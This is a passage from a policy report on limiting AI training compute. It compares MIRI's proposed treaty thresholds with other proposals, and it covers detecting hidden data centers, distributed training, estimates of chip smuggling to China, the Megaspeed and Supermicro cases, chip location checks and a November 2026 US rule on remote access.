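- any training run above 10^22 operations needs advance approval and monitoring;
- any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit.

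The limit of 10^24 operations is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, which no treaty could undo, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. Under the treaty, as under the EU's rules, an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation.

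A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and they would allow only training techniques from an approved list. These rules would apply in every member country, so a university in Brazil would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments. An international technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

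In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI acknowledged that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence. It compared the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff, and said a driver who doesn't know how far away the cliff is should brake. It also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time developers would be able to train more capable models with 10^24 operations. One reader replied that politicians might reject the limit because it was far below anything existing laws treat as dangerous.

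The limit of 10^24 operations predates this treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and its draft text proposed a ban above 10^24 operations and regulation from 10^21. Because training methods kept improving, the same limit allowed more capable models in 2025 than in 2023.

Limits on chips alone would weaken after the treaty came into force, because training would keep getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, 16 H100s could do what takes 432 today, and a limit of 16 would have to drop below a single H100 to hold abilities constant. Their treaty would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips. They call this ban controversial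 and normally a bad idea, but think it could be enforced through interviews and whistleblowers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### What 16 H100s can do

Few private individuals would have to register anything, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a registered facility. Owners could keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger data center and use them over a network.

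At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster at the limit performs

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Limit in the treaty | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Ban on further training of an older model | 10^23 | 6 months |
| Ban on training a new model | 10^24 | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which shortens the first figure to about a week and the last to two years. Under either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could easily do a training run that the treaty requires inspectors to approve. A run large enough to be banned would take so long that MIRI expects it would be unprecedented and might be noticed.

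The registration limit is far lower than any limit governments have adopted for clusters. The November 2026 US rule starts at about 760 H100s, and the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 started at about 101,000.

### Limits a thousandfold apart

Others have proposed much higher limits for similar purposes. In *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants to prevent a "runaway to superintelligence". *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to halt the training of uncontrollably powerful models.

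*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds. The table below adds each threshold's equivalent in H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight of training from | Speed banned above | Oversight of speed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
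| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,100 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (101 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,010 H100s) |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. Aguirre's speed limit restricts how fast a finished system can compute its answers as well as how fast someone can train one. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example of a first ceiling. Under their proposal, experts would revise the ceiling, and lower it when tests showed that developers could reach the same performance with less compute.

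All four groups worry about AI that humans cannot control, but they differ in how far they would let development continue, which explains much of the thousandfold gap between the limits of 10^24 and 10^27 operations. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the largest training run by October 2025 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, based on the paper's figures. Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was larger than any existing model's total, which left developers room to go a little further. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24, about 1/500 of the Grok 4 total, because they want to stop below the frontier, before anyone trains a system that could automate AI research.

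The groups also rely on their limits to different degrees. Aguirre describes his as a backstop and admits that such a cap is unlikely to prevent dangerous AI short of superintelligence. To address that danger, he proposes licensing, safety standards and strict legal liability for developers. The MIRI treaty relies almost entirely on the limit on training and the research ban.

A limit of 10^27 looked safer in 2025 than it does now. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models trained on fewer than 10^26 operations, so the two higher caps would have left developers at least a tenfold margin above such models. If superintelligence is possible with today's methods, these caps could easily be too loose to prevent it. A lower limit, however, would affect far more people. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations would cost around a million dollars, which many companies and universities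 can afford, whereas only a handful of companies could approach 10^27.

Compared with Aguirre's thresholds, *A Narrow Path* would make it much harder to train a large model on hardware unknown to regulators. Under its rules, the largest cluster that needs no license would take about eight years to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which model licensing begins. Under Aguirre's thresholds, such a cluster would take nine and a half months.

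### Finding undeclared data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks:

- making sure that registered facilities do not break the rules;
- making sure that newly made chips go only to registered facilities;
- finding existing facilities that nobody has declared.

They think governments could already manage the first task. Inspectors can stay on site, film the equipment, measure its power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to check the results. If doubts remain, they can cut the power. The second task is manageable because the chip supply chain is narrow, and governments could stop production if tracking failed. Both tasks become more expensive as a treaty's limits fall, but neither becomes impossible at any cluster size.

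Finding hidden facilities is the first task to fail as limits are lowered, because a small data center looks like an ordinary building. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site a tenth that size can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. Worldwide, only 335 to 1,325 data centers draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many other businesses.

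The next table compares these sizes with the strictest and loosest bans, again at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Size of facility | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations | Chance of finding it if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 10 months | High |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Fairly high |
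| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 29 days | 80 years | Much lower |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 800 years | Very low |

Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a ban at 10^27, since any single site that could break it within a few years would be large enough to see. They would be little help with a ban at 10^24. The registration limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find, and MIRI concedes that it "probably isn't reliably monitorable". But a 16-H100 cluster would need five years to reach 10^24. The treaty's more serious gap is between about 100 and 10,000 H100s, where a facility could break the ban within a year and outsiders might not notice.

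The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is limited to one test of a computer program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that an owner actively hiding a facility might conceal 10,000 H100s or, with difficulty, possibly even 100,000.

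Sales and company records can fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78 percent) of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent to identified sites. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden. Most known owners would presumably declare their chips if the law required it. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

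Scher and colleagues would leave the search for chips mainly to each country's own authorities, which can demand reports, examine sales records and question the technicians who build data centers. Other members could request surprise inspections. These tools are much stronger than satellites, but they depend on governments wanting to find the chips, and a government running a secret project would not want to. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the United States and China could check each other's efforts.

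The problem should be worst when a treaty begins, because the hidden stock could not grow if governments tracked all new chips from the factory, and most AI chips have a useful life of only a few years. Several proposals pay little attention to this stage. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain no measures for finding undeclared facilities. Aguirre's proposal relies instead on security features built into the chips, including location checks.

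### Training across distant sites

Limits on clusters are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two developments that could weaken this assumption. Large companies may train one model across several distant data centers, and groups of volunteers or small companies may pool their chips over the internet.

Splitting a training run across sites is mainly a problem for rules that count each site separately. Epoch AI worked out how a company could spread a ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical cable. The run would take at most about 5 percent longer than at one site. Each site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, so satellites could detect all of them. A regulator could address the problem by counting linked data centers as one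 cluster. Epoch AI expected companies to build single large campuses first because they are simpler to run.

Training across multiple sites over the ordinary internet is harder because the connections are thousands of times slower than those inside a data center. Researchers have reduced how often the sites need to communicate and how much data they exchange, but this makes training less efficient. In one set of experiments, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and the loss grows with more sites.

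The largest decentralized training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations by December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That was about a thousandth of what the largest models used. The size of these internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted they would catch up this decade, because organizers would struggle to gather enough chips.

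However, a treaty's limit stays fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. The largest runs conducted over the internet in 2025 were already well above the level at which the MIRI treaty requires monitoring, and the biggest used more than half the computing power at which the treaty bans training. At 20-fold growth a year, such runs would pass 10^24 operations within about two months and 10^27 after two and a half years. The second estimate is much less certain because it assumes that growth continues as the runs become very expensive. For comparison, Epoch AI calculated that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

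Modeling in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that distributed training weakens limits based only on a cluster's speed, and that regulators should therefore also count the cluster's memory.

Memory matters because chips have to hold the model they are training. The published draft of the MIRI treaty already includes a memory limit. A cluster would have to be registered if it exceeded either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory, which is 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20 chips, with 96 gigabytes each, have 1,344 gigabytes and would exceed the memory limit, although by TPP they match only about two H100s. The drawback of the memory limit is that it would also cover more small clusters used only to run finished models, since those models need a lot of memory too.

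### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a worldwide halt is that it would give up the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this loss but reply that people could keep using existing models, factories could keep making chips, and the treaty permits specialized AI for uses such as drug discovery. These exceptions would preserve much of what AI does today, but not what more capable general models might do later, and that loss would grow with every year of the halt. Whether the halt is worth it depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it.

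They also considered pausing later, when the danger was clearer, but argue that nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one existed, governments would have to control how people used it, which is much harder than controlling training. The treaty lets inspectors concentrate on training because of a judgment, made in August 2025, that running existing models would not do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment becomes weaker as models get better at AI research.

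A second group of critics fears that the treaty would concentrate power, because governments would know where nearly all AI chips were, inspect training code and keep track of researchers. The proposal acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers, and suggests narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. But it treats the present course as more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. It also doesn't answer the complaint that other countries would need American and Chinese permission for fairly small training runs, in exchange for a promise that the two largest AI powers would restrain themselves.

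Politics is the most immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders understand the risks, and they propose starting with less demanding steps, such as measures to build confidence and share information. US policy did not move toward such an agreement in 2026. BIS designed its January conditions on chip sales to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States, whereas a treaty would hold both countries to the same limit.

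Neither the United States nor China has much reason to stop first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

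## Smuggled and rented chips and the means of enforcement, 2023–2026

Hidden data centers would be a problem for a worldwide treaty, and US export controls already face a version of it. BIS knows how many chips it has licensed. But the purpose of a quantity limit is to restrict the compute that a country's developers can use, and for Chinese companies that total has four parts:

compute available = legal imports + Chinese production + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad.

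License records cover only the first part, and a rented chip may be in Malaysia or Japan, where its owner bought it legally. Ansari points out that export controls assume three abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when a dealer in a third country sends it on, and keeping forbidden buyers from getting the same compute through the cloud or from many weaker chips.

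### How many chips smugglers have moved

Early forecasts of smuggling were low. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips to be smuggled each year (CNAS 2023). Its next estimate, for 2024, had a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). For that study, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

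The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total smuggled to China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the number both from chips leaving the legal supply chain and from chips reaching users in China, because every smuggled chip goes through both stages.

For the first method, it listed the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false accusations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second method, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

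The share of smuggling that comes to light matters most. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed anything from 10 to 80 percent. Suppose that 60 percent of the 282,000 reached China, or about 169,000. The total is then

- 1.7 million if investigators and journalists noticed 10 percent of the smuggling;
- 680,000 if they noticed 25 percent;
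- 210,000 if they noticed 80 percent.

Allegations in two cases, one about employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other about the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 on the list, or 89 percent. No court had ruled on either case when Epoch AI published. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, reached a lower median of 452,000 through 2025. He started from the 2024 CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from the same study, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent.

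Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may have contained no restricted chips, but the gap makes a total in the low tens of thousands hard to believe.

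Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would make up 19 percent of its compute at the bottom of the range, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the top. All the H20s that China imported before the April 2025 ban provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median estimate for smuggled compute. The lowest estimate for smuggled compute is nearly six times the AI Diffusion Rule's allocation for a friendly country.

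### Three American prosecutions

The cases that prosecutors have brought differ enormously in size:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s that reached China | 1,776 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Four defendants, Florida | 400 A100s | 126 | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Indictment, November 2025 |
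| Supermicro employees, New York | About 80,000, half of them B200s | 141,000 | $2.5 billion | Indictment, March 2026 |

In the Texas case, the businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department valued the H100s and H200s they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. The number in the table covers only the chips that reached China, according to the plea agreement.

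The Florida indictment accuses two US citizens and two Chinese nationals of smuggling, money laundering and conspiring to violate the export control law. The Department of Justice says the alleged conduct lasted from September 2023 to November 2025. Besides the 400 A100s, prosecutors described a shipment of computers with H100s and another of standalone H200s, both of which agents stopped.

The New York indictment covers about 1,100 times as much computing power as the Florida one. Prosecutors say that Supermicro employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to an Asian company that could not have housed or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifies the value of servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly arrived. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers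 reached China. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

The US government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so it charged officers of three companies in the Aperia group with fraud, for allegedly making false statements about the servers they were buying. The Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges in July 2026, including money laundering. Epoch AI counts about 10,000 chips in the case, worth $250 million. Fraud is harder to prosecute when the supplier doesn't ask where the servers are going, because the charge depends on what the buyer told the supplier.

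### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, rented out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Suspicions of smuggling largely concern the other 50,000. Epoch AI estimates that these have the computing power of 111,000 H100s, because most are newer models.

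Chips missing from a count could have been in storage, in transit or at another site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It said on November 12, 2026, that it had hired an American law firm to carry out a full inventory. That could settle the question if outsiders can check the serial numbers.

Investigators in two countries had been looking into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents then inspected the company in Singapore, and the Justice Department took over the investigation, which is now criminal (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). The joint US statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and alleged no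 wrongdoing by Nvidia.

Singapore's police had opened a separate investigation in February 2025. They suspected that companies had bought servers, shipped them through Singapore to Malaysia and then sent them somewhere else, contrary to their declarations. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offense over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The ministry complained that it had received little help from US authorities or from Supermicro,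 whose records it needed.

The case became political in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some US officials suspected her of working with Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. The FBI assessed that the evidence did not show her to be a Chinese intelligence officer or asset, according to *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, 11 days after he left, with President Trump's public support.

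House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he told the senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that to his knowledge Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. These statements about belief leave open how closely Nvidia examined, before June 2025, a new company that was buying billions of dollars' worth of its products.

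Nvidia's independent directors widened their investigation to cover possible breaches of export controls, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked Commerce whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. The Senate committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

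### Subsidiaries and the guidance of May 31, 2026

A Chinese company could also buy chips openly abroad through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. The 2023 license requirement covered such sales, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations. When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, sellers were unsure whether the requirement still applied.

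An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on May 29, 2026, arguing that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions. On Sunday, May 31, BIS published its guidance, which confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said it had enforced the requirement continuously.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some Trump administration officials spent the following week arguing privately over whether their own policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese subsidiaries. The article puts the gap at nearly 18 months, but less than 13 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

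BIS has the better argument about what the government intended, because nobody in the administration had proposed to let Chinese subsidiaries buy freely. But the sellers' confusion was reasonable, since BIS took a year to answer in writing. BIS can fine an exporter for an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter broke the law willfully, which is hard to show when officials disagreed about what the law was.

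Chips that subsidiaries bought in this way are missing from the smuggling estimates unless someone then moved them into China.

### Renting instead of buying

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that rented chips abroad usually broke no rule. Export controls apply when someone ships an item or hands it over. A customer who sends data to a server in Japan and gets back a trained model never takes possession of a chip, and the Japanese company that owns the server is allowed to buy chips. Restrictions applied only in special cases, such as when the customer was on a sanctions list or the seller knew that the computing was for weapons or military intelligence. The 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies report large foreign training runs never became a final rule.

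The Wall Street Journal reported one such arrangement in November 2025. The Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat bought 32 Nvidia racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips, for about $100 million, and its customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The 2,304 chips equal about 5,800 H100s by TPP. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in 17 days at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

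In a larger case, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company. Those chips have the computing power of roughly 35,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about three months. The newspaper had reported a month earlier that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers.

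No public source shows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that these companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents from American cloud companies. The upper figure is a limit on what might be available to them, not a count of actual rentals. But the lower figure matches Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs identity checks on cloud customers to enforce even its existing policies.

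Renting chips undermines American control less than smuggling does in some respects, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time and investigators can request the contracts and billing records. But who owns the hardware makes no difference to the model it trains, so a ceiling on the chips shipped to China did little to limit training by a company that could rent the same chips in Osaka. BIS first put a general limit on this practice in November 2026.

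### The agency that has to check

BIS is a small agency for this task. It has fewer than 600 employees and enforces controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026. It keeps roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In recent years it has completed about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, visiting sites to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be.

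By comparison, Epoch AI counted about 800,000 TPUs shipped by Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than 500 for each check that BIS carries out in a year. The ratio exaggerates the difficulty of inspection, since many of those chips stay in Google's American data centers and one visit can cover a building with tens of thousands of chips. A few hundred visits could in principle reach most of the large sites in the countries BIS is worried about.

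Smaller buyers are harder to cover with inspections. The 400 A100s in the Florida case would fit in 50 ordinary servers, and a dealer can repeat such an order many times under different names. An inspection also shows only where the chips are that day, and they can be moved the following week. Inspections depend on the cooperation of the host government and the company, and Singapore's ministry described the BIS inspection of Megaspeed as voluntary. The supercomputer inspections of the 1990s had the same weaknesses, when exporters shipped hundreds of controlled machines a year.

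### Locating a chip by the time it takes to reply

Chips that report their own location could spare inspectors many of these visits. The usual proposal, a version of which BIS suggested to data center operators in the AI Diffusion Rule, works in three steps. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server then checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

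maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

Suppose a cloud company declares that a chip is in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, and the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 in practice because light moves more slowly through optical cable.

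A cheat can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. The method is weaker in other ways:

- A slow reply proves nothing, because an overloaded network also causes delay.
- A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, switched off or broken.
- Someone who extracts the secret key can put it in another device near the server.
- Near a border the timing has to be very tight. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so even a reply within one millisecond to a server there would not settle the matter.

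Timing also gives no information about the user. The chips that Tencent used in Japan would have passed every test, so location checks address the third part of the total at the start of this section but not the fourth.

They could still have helped in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia and BIS would have had the serial numbers of the chips that had stopped responding and the dates when they stopped, rather than a dispute over a gap of 50,000 between two counts. Inspectors could have started with those chips soon after they stopped responding.

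Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers, and that customers could choose whether to install it. A year later, Jensen Huang testified in the Senate that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. An optional tool mostly helps honest customers show that they are honest. Smugglers will leave it off, but that is evidence of smuggling only if nearly all other customers have it on.

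### Other measures on chips and in data centers

Ansari's review, published in April 2026, rated 20 hardware-level measures by how close they are to use. These five would help officials see what chips are doing:

| Measure | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Usable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognizes AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
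| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can split its work among several providers |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot separate AI from other heavy computing |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

The recognition software correctly identified AI training 95 percent of the time in tests, but the operators were not trying to hide anything. Counting operations on the chip would come closest to enforcing a limit in FLOP. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's internal software can access them. Leading chip companies could take 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which could then take another four years to spread widely enough to matter. Counted from the date of the review,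 that would be late 2031 at the earliest and perhaps 2034.

Ansari found that the measures a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also argued that a realistic security standard would not require a chip to resist every attack if tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. This standard would be easier for engineers to meet, but someone would still have to inspect the chips in person, which would add to the work of an agency with few inspectors.

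### Two bills and the objections to them

Members of Congress have tried to require location checks and to bring renting under export law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a bipartisan House version. The bill would require controlled AI chips to have location verification before export, starting six months after the law took effect. Exporters would have to tell BIS when they learned of diversion or tampering, and Commerce would have to study further security mechanisms.

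The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for using controlled chips over a network, as it does for shipping them. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. On November 12, 2026, a week before the new BIS rule took effect, senators sent a letter still pressing Commerce to deal with remote access and smuggling.

Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments could also use any built-in means of remote control. The company also had a commercial reason to worry, because Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier to explain whether the H20 contained such features, and had cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

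Foster, a former physicist and chip designer, replied that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Supporters also distinguish a location check from a kill switch, since a chip that signs a number and sends it back gives nobody the power to turn it off. They are right about this, and Nvidia's decision to deploy its own software makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is unsafe or impractical. Reber's warning is more persuasive about what might follow. The bill requires a study that could recommend stronger controls, and a foreign customer deciding whether to depend on American chips for ten years will consider those too.

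The timing should cost little, because a signature takes a fraction of a second and the servers can be ordinary ones. Most of the expense would come from protecting the keys, keeping the software running across many customers' networks and investigating chips that stop responding. Six months is little time to change hardware, so the first version would probably have to rely on features of existing chips, and a well-equipped smuggler might defeat them. Most known smuggling has gone through dealers and shell companies using false paperwork, and even an imperfect check would make that much harder.

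## The November 2026 limit on computing power supplied to Chinese companies

While the Remote Access Security Act was pending in the Senate, the Trump administration restricted rented chips by regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came out on November 16 and took effect three days later. It limits how much computing power a data center abroad may supply to Chinese companies without a license. It also requires licenses for chips going to five more countries and formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

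The text uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI", following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip, and "SI" does not refer here to the smarter-than-human systems that MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent.

### What needs a license

BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. The license requirement applies to the chips rather than the rental of computing capacity, so whether a shipment needs a license now depends on whom the data center will serve.

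A supplier needs a license if all of these are true:

- the goods are AI chips or servers under codes 3A090 or 4A090, or related software and technology;
- they will go to a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau;
- the supplier has "knowledge" of this, which includes having strong reason to believe it.

The data center can be anywhere outside the United States, including Japan, Norway or Malaysia. Indirect access also counts, such as when a broker in Singapore rents 1,000 H200s from a Malaysian operator and sublets them to a company in Shanghai.

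Foreign manufacturers can't avoid the rule by building American chips into their own products. US export law does not normally cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster reports that this allowance does not apply here when anyone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use.

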